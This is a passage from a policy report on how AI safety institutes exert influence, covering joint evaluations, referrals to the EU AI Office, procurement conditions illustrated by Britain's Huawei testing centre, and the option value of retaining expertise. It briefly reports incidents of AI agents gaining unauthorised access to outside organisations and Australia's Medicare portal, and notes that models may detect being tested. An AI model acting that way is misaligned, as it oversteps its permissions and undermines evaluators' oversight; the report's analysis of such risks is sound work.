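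The United States did not take part in the third exercise. The Network had published no further one by October 2026, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

These exercises are only loosely connected to catastrophic risk, since fraud and leaked passwords do real damage but not on that scale. Language does matter to catastrophic risk, because a person anywhere can translate a request for help with a pathogen into whichever language a model's safeguards handle worst. Weak safeguards in Kiswahili are therefore a problem for London too. But none of the exercises tested biological safeguards across languages, which would be an obvious subject for a fourth. The reports on the second and third exercises also omit which model got which score, so they put little pressure on any developer.

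### Who chose the questions

Adan and colleagues went through the reports and recorded what each member did, which the table summarises. Every leader also ran models. "Helped" means that an institute translated, checked, analysed or commented, but is not recorded as running a model. The pilot report names only its three leaders, so the other members, marked with a dash, may have done more than the table shows.

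| Institute | Pilot (2024) | Languages and cybersecurity (February 2025) | Agents (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led | Co-led | Co-led |
| United Kingdom | Led | Co-led | Co-led |
| Japan | – | Co-led | Helped |
| United States | Led | Helped | Absent |
| Australia | – | Ran models | Ran models |
| France | – | Helped, and supplied a benchmark | Ran models |
| South Korea | – | Helped | Ran models |
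| EU AI Office | – | Helped | Ran models |
| Kenya | – | Helped | Helped, and wrote new tasks |
| Canada | – | Helped | Helped |

Kenya's institute shows what a small member can and can't get from this arrangement. In the second exercise it checked answers in Kiswahili. In the third it wrote ten new tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud, along with the tools an agent would need to attempt them. These tasks made up about 6 per cent of the set, and other members might well not have thought of them. But Singapore ran and scored them with its own platform and instruments, and there is no sign Kenya could have repeated the test without help.

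Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation doesn't give a country authority over it. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of the work.

Singapore is the best evidence for the more hopeful view. The city-state has no leading frontier developer, yet it led or co-led all three exercises and made language a central subject of two. By early 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed languages and cultures among eight points of agreement between the members. Singapore also had its own testing software, Moonshot, and a dozen people credited on each of the two later reports, compared with Kenya's four. Wealth alone doesn't explain the difference, since Canada is rich and has no recorded model runs either, though it may have preferred to do other work.

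Privileged access to models explains even less about who set the agenda, at least in the first two exercises, because anyone could download the models. Influence came from having staff and a working platform. An institute that wants a say in the agenda can therefore get one fairly cheaply by learning to run tests itself.

Small members have less influence over tests of models that developers haven't released. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, Britain was the only government outside the United States known to have access, according to *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos*. Kenya or Canada could not have tested that model, however good their questions were. New dangers usually appear first in the strongest unreleased models, so small members have the most influence over the tests that matter least for catastrophic risk.

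### The guidance of July 2026

Before the Network first met, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) urged members in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* to seek agreement on safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. The Network completed its first guidance, *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, the Network's initials, 2026), in July 2026. This guidance is narrower, covering automated tests of what a model can do, and is for outside evaluators who use tests built by others.

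Much of the advice addresses problems that came up in the joint exercises. An evaluator should use roughly 70 to 80 per cent of the questions to refine the instructions it gives the model, and report scores only on the rest. Otherwise the score partly measures how well the evaluator fitted the instructions to the questions. Evaluators should also check automated graders against human judgement on a sample. They should keep full logs and read some of them, because a model may find the answers online or notice that it is being tested.

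The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards, agents or a model's tendencies, or studies of whether AI helps people do harm. These bear most directly on catastrophic risk, and the Network plans to work on agents next. The guidance also does not explain how to build a new test, which an institute needs to know if no existing test covers its language or local frauds.

It is unclear whether anyone has adopted the guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), which announced it, names no evaluator, company or government that has. Only five months have passed, and an evaluator could follow it without telling anyone.

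The Network's guidance could gain legal weight through the European Union. The EU's code of practice requires developers' evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the AI Office could use the guidance to judge whether they are. Evaluators and developers outside the EU would then have reason to follow the same guidance.

The text cites an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, for detail at almost every step and recommends British and Singaporean software as examples. This reuse of good work is mostly sensible, but it lets countries with enough staff to write their own detailed methods set the starting point for everyone else.

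### Passing a finding to someone with powers

For a referral to a partner regulator to reduce the risk, the institute has to know something the regulator doesn't, and its agreements and secrecy rules have to let it share that information. The law the regulator enforces has to cover the problem, and the regulator has to use its power. The developer then has to change the model everywhere, because if it only withdraws the model from the regulator's territory, people elsewhere can still use it to start a pandemic that crosses borders.

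The EU AI Office is the natural recipient. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information and access to models, order developers to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

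The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, spoke publicly about such requests. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests over two incidents that summer, the hack of Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

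Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story, adds that the Office acted because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Neither the incidents nor the requests appear to have involved a finding by a partner institute. Private referrals may exist, and the Office has had these powers for only four months, but there is no public record of a partner institute's finding leading the Office to use them.

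UK AISI had tested Mythos by April 2026 and published its findings. The European Commission could read its partner's results but still wanted its own access to the model, and a spokesman said it would use the powers it would gain in August to get that access if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. In June, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA was testing both models by September.

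The AI Office might have to defend a fine in court, so it has good reason to want its own evidence and is unlikely to order a change because a partner institute in London told it to. A partner's finding would be more useful as a tip about where to look. Such tips would help the Office, since TNW reports that it began enforcement with 36 people.

### Why findings stay where they are

Developers share unreleased models under agreements that limit what an institute may pass on. Under an early American arrangement with the company Scale AI, for example, developers could have a model tested once and, "if desired", share the results with the other institutes, according to Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*.

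A developer has a strong reason to refuse when one of the recipients can fine it. An institute known for reporting companies to EU regulators would probably get access to fewer models before release. If so, it could lose several later chances to get flaws fixed privately because of one successful referral. Referral therefore makes most sense for a grave flaw that the developer has already declined to fix.

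Secrecy is a separate barrier to sharing findings. The most serious findings about weapons or hacking may draw on classified knowledge, which Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia can exchange through the Five Eyes alliance. The EU AI Office, unlike those countries' institutes, can give orders to developers, but the EU is not part of the alliance. Britain and the EU have an agreement on exchanging classified information, but it permits sharing without requiring it.

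Institutes also have different jobs. Singapore's institute works on language and everyday misuse, UK AISI concentrates on security, and the AI Office must enforce the AI Act. A finding that worries one of them may be outside another's remit, and lawyers already dispute whether the Act covers the incidents that Virkkunen's officials are asking about.

An institute could get around some of this by sharing a method instead of a result. If UK AISI told the AI Office how to test for a certain weakness, without mentioning any company, the Office could run the test with access it had obtained itself. The Office might also get an institute's private report from the developer that received it. Virkkunen said the Office's requests covered external evaluation, which includes such a report. It isn't public whether the Office has asked for one.

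### Britain, Canada and the middle powers

Pairs of institutes can go further than the whole Network, because two governments that trust each other can share more. The clearest recent example is the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), which the two countries announced on 13 October. It builds on an agreement from May 2024. The two countries promise to work on common security standards, share more information (including through the Five Eyes), and hold regular exchanges about new capabilities and test methods. Their institutes will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

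The word "explore" is weak, and the partnership is so far only a statement of intent. It came within weeks of the White House asking American developers to withhold models from Britain, which suggests that losing access to those models was a motive. But closer ties with Canada would not have restored access, since Canada relies on the same few American companies.

Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, published a gloomy and a hopeful view of such cooperation in 2026. In March, *Breaking the deadlock* called global coordination close to impossible for now, because the United States and China put national advantage first and middle powers are falling further behind in AI capacity. It recommended preparing for the period after an AI crisis, when governments might be readier to act. In October, *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* argued that other middle powers increasingly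 see the need to work together and that Britain should help them do it.

The two views are more compatible than they seem. Middle powers can't make Washington and Beijing agree, but they can build shared methods and working relationships that would be useful if a crisis made the two governments more willing to do so. Other countries' interest in UK AISI's Mythos test suggests some demand for this. But Kendall was careful to say that working with other countries would not weaken ties with the United States, which Reuters described as home to the five companies that control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

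A group of middle powers would have more bargaining power than Britain alone if its members all insisted on the same terms for testing. A developer can refuse one medium-sized country without losing much, but refusing Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia together would be awkward. The British and Canadian announcement doesn't commit either country to insisting on shared terms, and even if it did, a request from the White House would probably carry more weight with developers.

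For Canada, the staff exchanges may be the most valuable part. Its institute has no recorded model runs in the joint exercises, and a few people who had spent six months running tests in London could help it start. They would also learn how a developer reacts to bad news, which no guidance document covers.

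## Using buyers' conditions to influence foreign developers

A government that cannot give orders to a foreign developer may still be one of its customers. It decides what its ministries buy, and it can tell the banks, hospitals and utilities it supervises what to require of their suppliers. A safety institute would supply the tests that those requirements cite. For example, a health ministry might refuse to buy any model whose safeguards the institute's testers had broken within a day.

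Buyers' conditions can lower catastrophic risk only if buyers follow the institute's advice, even when that means giving up the best model available. Their business must be worth more to the developer than the cost of meeting the condition, and the developer must not be able to replace them easily. Buyers must also not switch to a model that no condition covers. Finally, the condition has to concern catastrophic risk, but ministries and banks buying software worry mostly about problems that have little to do with it, such as leaked data or wrong answers.

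Britain's treatment of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei is the best-documented test of this idea. Britain got unusual access to Huawei's products and many repairs to them, but much less change in how the company worked. Governments have begun to set terms for buyers of AI, though rarely with catastrophic risk in mind.

### What a threat to stop buying is worth

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year (all figures here are invented). One country supplies 2 per cent of that, or $1 billion, and a tenth of the country's share, or $100 million, comes from its public sector. The country's institute finds a weak safeguard that would cost $20 million to fix, and the government says it will stop buying until the developer fixes it. The developer should give in, because the repair would cost less than the $100 million in lost sales. If fixing the problem instead required delaying a release,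 at a cost of $1 billion, the developer would do better to lose the customer.

The developer would lose less than the full value of the sales, because it would also save the cost of serving the customer. If 40 per cent of sales is profit, the public sector is worth $40 million a year to the developer. The fix is then worth making only if the developer thinks the government is more than 50 per cent likely to carry out its threat. Officials who have built their services around a model may find it hard to convince the developer of that.

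A government can make more sales depend on the condition by extending it to firms it supervises, which in this example spend another $300 million, or by buying jointly with nine similar countries.

| Who sets the condition (all figures invented) | Yearly sales at stake | Yearly profit at stake | Outweighs a $20m fix? | Outweighs a $1bn delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One public sector | $100m | $40m | Yes | No |
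| One public sector and supervised firms | $400m | $160m | Yes | No |
| Ten public sectors | $1bn | $400m | Yes | No |
| Ten public sectors and supervised firms | $4bn | $1.6bn | Yes | Yes |

If ten public sectors act together, the sales at risk equal the cost of the delay, but the developer's profit on those sales is much smaller. A ban would have to last about three years, costing the developer $1.2 billion, before the delay became the cheaper choice. The ten would also have to accept the same test, make the threat together and stick to it even if the developer offered one of them a discount. Joint purchasing is therefore most promising for moderately expensive repairs, which one country can't force but ten probably can.

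The arithmetic doesn't account for reputation. A developer may care about a small customer because other customers are watching, and Britain's arrangement with Huawei depended on that.

### How Britain came to test Huawei's equipment

In 2005 BT, which runs much of Britain's telephone network, signed a contract with Huawei for part of a £10 billion upgrade. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013) reports that officials had known of Huawei's interest since 2003 but did not tell ministers until 2006. The government had a legal power to intervene, but it would have had to compensate BT, and officials thought the trade, financial and diplomatic consequences would be too serious.

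The government feared that China could exploit weaknesses in Huawei's equipment to spy on British telecoms traffic or disrupt it. As more operators bought from Huawei, the government suggested that the company set up a centre to look for those weaknesses. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010.

Huawei owned and fully funded the centre and employed its staff, who were British nationals with security clearance. The director had been a deputy director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ, and later its branch the NCSC, led the government's technical dealings with the centre and approved its programme of work.

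Huawei had a commercial reason to agree. The United States and Australia distrusted the company, and it wanted to show other governments that it had nothing to hide. The committee described using Huawei's concern for its reputation as "a significant achievement". But Huawei was slow to cooperate. It began to release all the code the centre needed only in March 2012, and GCHQ reported that some senior Huawei staff had tried to reduce the cost of the requirements.

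British buyers were not always dependable. GCHQ encouraged operators to use the centre and to put security terms in their contracts, which it called "the most fragile part" of its strategy. Only three of the five operators with Huawei equipment used the centre, even though Huawei was paying for the tests. The government said it encouraged use of the centre only where the equipment served critical networks or a large number of people. The committee doubted that the other two operators, both major broadband providers, were too small to matter.

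The committee also objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself, and wanted GCHQ to employ the centre's staff. A review by the National Security Adviser, the UK government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), rejected that proposal because Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of its own suppliers, and outsiders would have had trouble seeing the code those agreements covered. The review instead recommended an oversight board chaired by a senior GCHQ official, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair and members from government departments and the telecoms operators. It also gave GCHQ the lead in choosing the centre's senior staff and proposed a yearly audit of the centre's independence.

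The centre's staff could read Huawei's source code and question its engineers, whereas most AI institutes can only send queries to a finished model. The staff had this access because they were Huawei employees, which also made outsiders doubt them.

### What the centre found and what Huawei changed

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) advised that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks. The board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) offered only "limited assurance", and its *Annual Report 2019* (2019) found no material progress since the previous report.

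The centre had about 40 staff by then. In 2019 they tested 42 products and four larger parts of operators' networks, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). They normally reported each weakness to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time, so operators did not depend on Huawei to tell them. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as default passwords and poor handling of memory. The NCSC thought that Huawei's poor programming, not the Chinese state, had caused them, and that any capable attacker could exploit them.

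Huawei did repair individual faults. In 2019 the centre found critical weaknesses in broadband equipment, and operators had to take extraordinary steps to contain the risk. Huawei's first repair introduced another major fault, so the NCSC told it to rewrite the code. By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed all the weaknesses and rewritten some of the code, and the centre had examined the new version.

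Huawei was slower to deal with an outdated operating system on a very large number of circuit boards across the country, taking 18 months to begin. By the end of 2019, 17 per cent of the boards had new software or had been replaced. Huawei and the operators dealt with another 35 per cent in 2020, and 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter still to be dealt with. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) adds that Huawei effectively fixed every vulnerability the centre reported during 2020.

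The same report made allowance for the pandemic but found "no overall improvement" that year in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* had called the board's findings "vital input" and described a company-wide programme to transform its software engineering, with an initial budget of $2 billion. The NCSC saw no evidence that the money was more than a proposed budget for unspecified activities. The centre then found significant vulnerabilities in a product that had been through the programme.

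The programme was due to run until 2023, so the board was judging it early. Even so, the pattern fits the arithmetic above. Huawei would repair a fault to keep British customers and its reputation, but changing how it built software was a much larger and more expensive task. British pressure may have helped start the programme without being enough to make it work.

### Why Britain removed Huawei from 5G

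None of these findings led directly to a ban. In 2019 Norman Lamb, chair of the Commons Science and Technology Committee, told ministers that MPs had found no technical grounds for excluding Huawei completely, according to Computer Weekly's *No technical grounds to ban Huawei, DCMS told*.

In January 2020 the government instead decided that operators must keep Huawei out of the sensitive core of their networks and limit it to 35 per cent of the outer part, which connects phones to masts. The NCSC's advice (2020) also made any use of Huawei equipment depend on a security plan that the agency oversaw and that included the centre. The Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020) reports that the NCSC called the 35 per cent figure a judgement, not a scientific calculation. The agency also told the committee that cyber security alone could not justify excluding Huawei completely.

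On 15 May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions to stop manufacturers anywhere from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed. The NCSC changed its advice for two reasons. First, Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or build an alternative to the American tools, a job the agency thought would normally take decades. Second, the centre could no longer receive the affected equipment and designs for testing, because it was part of Huawei's British company, which was on the American sanctions list.

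Huawei and the NCSC solved the second difficulty in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company. But on 14 July, ministers had already banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of that year and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The UK government's announcement, *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, attributes this to the American sanctions. The oversight board had no input into the decision.

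British evidence therefore contributed to the January limits, but the July ban resulted mainly from American policy. The evidence still mattered in July, because Huawei's record in software engineering made the NCSC doubt that the company could redesign its products safely. Britain might have given a company with a better record more time.

The Defence Committee's view that both geopolitics and technical considerations shaped the policy is better supported than the view that the technical case was a pretext, which some people hold. The Express Tribune's *UK banned Huawei because of 'US pressure'* (2022) quotes Vince Cable, a former business secretary, as saying that Britain acted "because the Americans told us we should do it", but Cable had left office in 2015 and was not involved in the decision.

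The ban was expensive because three companies supplied nearly all the radio equipment, and excluding Huawei left Britain with only two. Ministers expected the year's restrictions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years, although Ericsson, a competitor, reportedly disputed such estimates. The NCSC thought the risk was high enough to advise against any use of Huawei's post-sanctions equipment, but warned that avoiding it would harm the security and resilience of British networks.

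AI buyers can switch suppliers more easily than buyers of physical infrastructure, because changing models doesn't require construction work. A buyer's threat to leave one developer is more believable if another is ready to meet the buyer's condition. The threat is much weaker if all the leading developers object to the condition, as they probably would to a delay.

### What governments require when they buy AI

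Governments already attach many conditions to AI purchases. In April 2025 the White House budget office told American agencies to avoid dependence on one supplier and to stop suppliers from training their models on non-public government data without consent. An order that July required agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Canadian departments must assess the impact of an automated system before using it to make decisions about people. Japan's Digital Agency issued guidance in May 2025 to help ministries buy and use generative AI.

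These are reasonable concerns for a buyer, except perhaps the ideology, but they have little to do with whether a model could help someone start a pandemic. The American order shows that a large customer is willing to use its purchases to influence how developers train models. A government could use the same method to encourage biological safeguards.

Governments have also refused to use particular models. In February 2025 Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices, and several South Korean ministries blocked access to its service. Both governments were mainly worried about data security. CAISI's critical evaluation of DeepSeek came out months later, so it can't have prompted either decision.

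South Korea's privacy regulator obtained more from DeepSeek, which suspended new downloads of its app there that month and resumed them in April, after changing its privacy practices. The regulator had legal powers, which a buyer lacks, but the episode suggests that a foreign developer will make some concessions to keep a medium-sized market.

There seems to be no public case of a ministry making a purchase conditional on a safety institute's result for a named model. Britain would be a natural place to start because it has the most experienced institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help write the requirements for firms that evaluate AI in critical infrastructure. Britain's national accreditation body could then certify the firms that met them, giving departments a list of evaluators to hire.

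The proposal would regulate testers' quality and let each buyer decide what result is good enough. That could still help, because a water company has no way to tell a competent evaluator from a poor one. It would also spare UK AISI from testing every product a department might buy. But ministers would have to widen the institute's mandate, and the proposal would influence developers only if departments then rejected models that did badly.

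The British government may be reluctant to refuse to buy frontier models. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the urgent use of such models to find weaknesses in government systems, after earlier exercises had found more than 400. Developers know that a government that relies on these models to defend itself would hurt its own security by refusing to buy them.

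### Banks and other supervised firms

Financial supervisors have more influence over buyers than procurement offices do, because they can act against a bank that ignores them. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on managing AI risk. They cover every financial institution in Singapore and all kinds of AI.

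The part on AI from outside suppliers matters most for foreign developers. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that an institution is accountable for the AI in the services it provides, even if another company developed or operates it. A bank therefore cannot excuse a failure by saying that a foreign developer supplied the model. Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*, a commentary on the draft, adds that MAS's existing outsourcing expectations also apply to these suppliers.

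This gives banks a reason to ask developers for evidence, and an institute's tests could provide it more cheaply than each bank could on its own. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the key expectations as clear accountability, managing risks throughout a system's life, controlling third-party risks and responding in proportion to the danger. But none of them refers to tests by Singapore's AI safety institute.

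The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) lets each financial firm adapt its approach to its own risks. That suits a sector in which one firm uses AI to sort emails and another to approve loans. But a developer may then receive dozens of different requests, none backed by the whole sector's spending. If MAS recognised one test and expected every bank to ask for the result, the banks' requests would work more like joint purchasing within a single country.

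The timetable is slow compared with the pace of AI development. The expectations on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS will also consult firms in 2027 on whether they need more guidance on AI agents.

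A bank shares only some of the concerns of someone worried about catastrophe. Both want to know whether an agent will exceed its instructions or let an attacker take control of it. But a bank has no commercial reason to ask whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen, because the bank would not be liable and its customers would not notice. A banking supervisor would have to add that question, and it might reasonably reply that bioweapons are outside its remit.

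Britain plans to reach a wider group of firms. Narayan said the government would amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to reduce AI-driven risk across essential services and to have organisations identify and report serious incidents and near misses. The amendments are also meant to address loss of control, so they bear more directly on catastrophic risk than the Singaporean guidelines do. In October, ministers had not yet settled many of the details.

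An institute could learn from incident reports which failures occur in real use, then build tests for them. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned that this depends on what counts as an incident and whether firms notice one in time. An OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal took months to come to light. If a hospital hasn't detected an incident, it can't report it or add a term addressing it to its supplier's contract.

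### Models without a contract

Buyers' conditions have much less influence over developers of open-weight models. Anyone can use these models without signing a purchase contract, so a developer loses little or no money when a ministry refuses to use one. Leaving a model off an approved list also won't deter someone planning an attack from using it.

A government can still set terms for companies that run open models for others. If a hospital rents an open model from a cloud provider, the contract can require filters, monitoring and a test by the institute. These terms protect the hospital and its patients, but they don't affect a copy that an attacker has on their own computer.

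Strict conditions on closed models could even increase risk. If a developer refuses to meet them, or raises its price to cover the cost, some buyers will move to an open model with weaker safeguards. An institute should therefore test the likely substitutes before it advises a ministry to drop a supplier, and the ministry should apply the same conditions to those substitutes.

### Harm from models the country never bought

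A country could buy only well-tested models and still suffer a pandemic that someone abroad started with the help of a different model. Conditions on its purchases protect it from this only if they lead developers to change the models they sell to everyone.

Developers could meet a buyer's conditions by making a safer edition for that customer alone. Huawei's case shows how hard this can be to detect. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators were using five versions of its 5G base station. Huawei said they all belonged to a global product line, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had no evidence of this. British testers could confirm that Huawei had fixed the equipment in Britain, but not that customers elsewhere had received the same fixes.

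A developer can easily make a separate government edition of a language model by putting a stricter filter in front of the same model for government customers and leaving everyone else's filter unchanged. The ministry would get what it paid for, but the stricter filter would not apply to most people who might try to use the model to make bioweapons.

A better condition would cover the developer's conduct as well as the product. The government could buy only from companies that give its institute every frontier model before release, or that apply the same biological safeguards to all their customers. Public procurement law may not allow this, since many countries require conditions to relate to what the government is buying. A ministry could argue that it can't trust one model from a company that withholds its others from the institute, but it should expect a rejected bidder to challenge this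 argument in court.

Early access is probably the most realistic condition to set. It would burden a developer much less than a delayed launch, so even a modest public sector spends enough to make refusal unattractive. It would also give an institute access that no country without legal powers over developers can now count on. The condition would fail if the developer's own government forbade it to share the model, because the developer would then lose the sale even if it wanted to cooperate. American sanctions similarly stopped Huawei from sending equipment to Banbury.

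## Keeping expertise ready for a later regulator

An institute could be worth its budget even if no developer, buyer or foreign partner acted on its findings. A government that declines to regulate frontier AI today may change its mind after an accident, an election or an alarming test. If it already employs people who know how to test the models, it can write a better law and bring it into force sooner than a government that has to hire them first.

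Britain's AI minister made a version of this argument from history in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan recalled that Parliament passed laws to protect children in mills and factories, but that they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it created a factory inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The example shows why a law needs capable officials, but it is weaker support for having officials without a law, because the inspectors had rules to enforce from the start.

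### What option value means

Option value is the value of keeping a future choice open. Two papers from 1974 developed the idea for irreversible decisions. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by Arrow and Fisher, considers whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain. *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, by Henry, shows that a planner who compares only average outcomes will choose the irreversible course too often, because the averages leave out the benefit of deciding later with more knowledge.

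Suppose a dam would be worth £60 million, and the valley it would flood is equally likely to be worth £100 million or nothing (all figures here are invented). The valley is worth £50 million on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam. But suppose the planner can wait a year, at a cost of £5 million in lost electricity, and find out what the valley is worth. The planner would then keep a valley worth £100 million half the time and build a dam worth £55 million the other half, for an average of £77.5 million. That is £17.5 million more than building at once.

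Waiting is worthwhile only if one learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. A planner who delays a dam and learns nothing will build it anyway and lose £5 million by waiting. If somebody else floods the valley first, whatever the planner has learned is useless. A safety institute is meant to learn while the state waits, and to keep the state able to act.

This theory is not an argument for putting off regulation. Parliament can repeal a bad law, though repeal has its downsides, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, or undo a pandemic. A law that delays a dangerous release therefore does more to keep future options open than to close them. Anyone who wants to wait has to believe that little irreversible harm will happen in the meantime.

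That was a respectable view in 2024. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a joint paper with people from industry, universities and campaign groups, judged that existing models posed limited risks to security and did not justify restrictive rules. It recommended a narrow law to build the government's regulatory capacity and improve the science of testing. Two years later, models were breaking into UK AISI's hardest test network, and AISI was warning the Prime Minister about loss of control. AISI has now done the learning, and its findings point towards acting sooner.

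### What two years would be worth

Invented numbers can again illustrate the value of being ready. Suppose a good law on frontier AI would be worth £1 billion for each year it was in force over the next ten years. Without an institute, the state needs two years to prepare, so the law is in force for eight years and is worth £8 billion if it passes. If it has a 50 per cent chance of passing, its expected value is £4 billion.

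An institute costs £250 million in total and removes the need for two years of preparation, so the law can be in force for the full ten years. If the law still has a 50 per cent chance of passing, its expected value is £5 billion, or £4.75 billion after paying for the institute, which leaves the state £750 million better off than it would be without one.

The institute might also change the chance that a law passes, and some critics think it makes one less likely. If p is the chance of a law with the institute in place, the state does better when:

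10p − 0.25 > 4, or p > 0.425

So the institute could cut the chance of a law from 50 to 43 per cent and still be worth having. That margin depends heavily on how much time the institute saves.

| Preparation time saved (all figures invented) | Expected value of the law without an institute | Chance of a law above which the institute pays |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | £4bn | 42.5% |
| One year | £4.5bn | 47.5% |
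| Six months | £4.75bn | 50% |

An institute that saves only six months breaks even if it doesn't change the chance of a law, and loses money if it makes a law even slightly less likely.

The example leaves out some benefits. An institute may improve the law, or find that no law is needed, and its private work with developers may reduce risk in the meantime. The example also treats every year as equally valuable. If the next two years are the most dangerous of the ten, saving them is worth far more than £2 billion.

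The EU's AI Act provides a rough check on the two-year figure. It entered into force in August 2024, but the AI Office could enforce its rules for general-purpose models only from August 2026. Legislators allowed that time partly for companies to adapt, so a fully staffed institute would not have eliminated the whole delay.

### Whether the expertise lasts

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with bringing top technical people into government for less than the private sector pays. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament, counted more than 100 technical specialists at the institute. There seem to be no good public figures on how long they stay. They presumably join partly to test models that few outsiders have seen. If so, the institute would lose staff as well as findings after a lasting loss of access.

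Developers also hire people who know how government works. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. Clifford was not on the institute's staff, but a company facing a new regulator would obviously have uses for someone who had spent three years testing models for the state.

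Even staff who stay fall behind if they stop working on new models. The Zero Energy results surprised UK AISI's staff even though they had been testing frontier models continuously. After two years without access, a team's knowledge would be of models that nobody used any more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee therefore wants the government to "constantly refresh" its capabilities as well as retain them. So the £250 million in the example has to cover continuous work, not just initial training.

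The UK and US institutes have both survived changes of government. A Conservative government founded UK AISI, Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, and Andy Burnham kept it when he became Prime Minister in July 2026. In the exchange that Byrne transcribed, Burnham credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with establishing the institute and called it "a global asset". The American institute continued after the president who created it left office, though under a new name and with more emphasis on standards and innovation.

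An institute is more likely to lose its purpose gradually than to be shut down. The Tony Blair Institute's paper cited Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which was supposed to become an independent body but never did, and judged the Centre less effective as a result. The paper recommended that UK AISI have a basis in law and some distance from ministers. UK AISI is still inside a government department, so a minister who found it inconvenient could redirect its staff without asking Parliament.

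### What testers can and cannot prepare

A regulator needs people who can find out how a model fails, and people who can write rules that courts will uphold, gather evidence that will hold up on appeal and treat rival companies alike. UK AISI has shown that it has people who can find out how models fail. Its staff have never had to do the other work, so nobody knows how well they would do it.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in British law, and UK AISI's experience bears directly on several of them: independent checks of companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, containment of models during training, and safeguards for irreversible releases. UK AISI could also advise on what kind of access a law should require developers to give, because it has spent three years requesting such access. It has much less to offer on liability, compensation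 or whistleblower protection.

The first gap is the lack of an agreed definition of acceptable risk. UK AISI can measure how much a model helps an inexperienced person work with a virus, but it can't decide how much help is too much. The committee thinks the government must make that decision and answer to Parliament for it. An institute can therefore shorten the technical preparation but not the political preparation, which has taken longer in Britain.

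Existing regulators could use some of this expertise without waiting for a new law. The Tony Blair Institute's paper found that many of them lacked money, powers and knowledge of AI. The government had given them £10 million to improve, a small fraction of what it planned to spend on UK AISI. The paper suggested that the regulators could all share UK AISI's tools and the information it gets from developers. Sharing these is probably the cheapest way to find out whether a tester's knowledge helps with enforcement.

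### Law as a threat

The option can have value even if nobody exercises it. Companies may cooperate with an institute because they expect a law if they don't. A developer that thinks only about money will cooperate when:

K < (r − c) × H

Here K is the cost of cooperating, r is the chance of a law if companies refuse, c is the chance of a law if they cooperate, and H is what the law would cost the developer.

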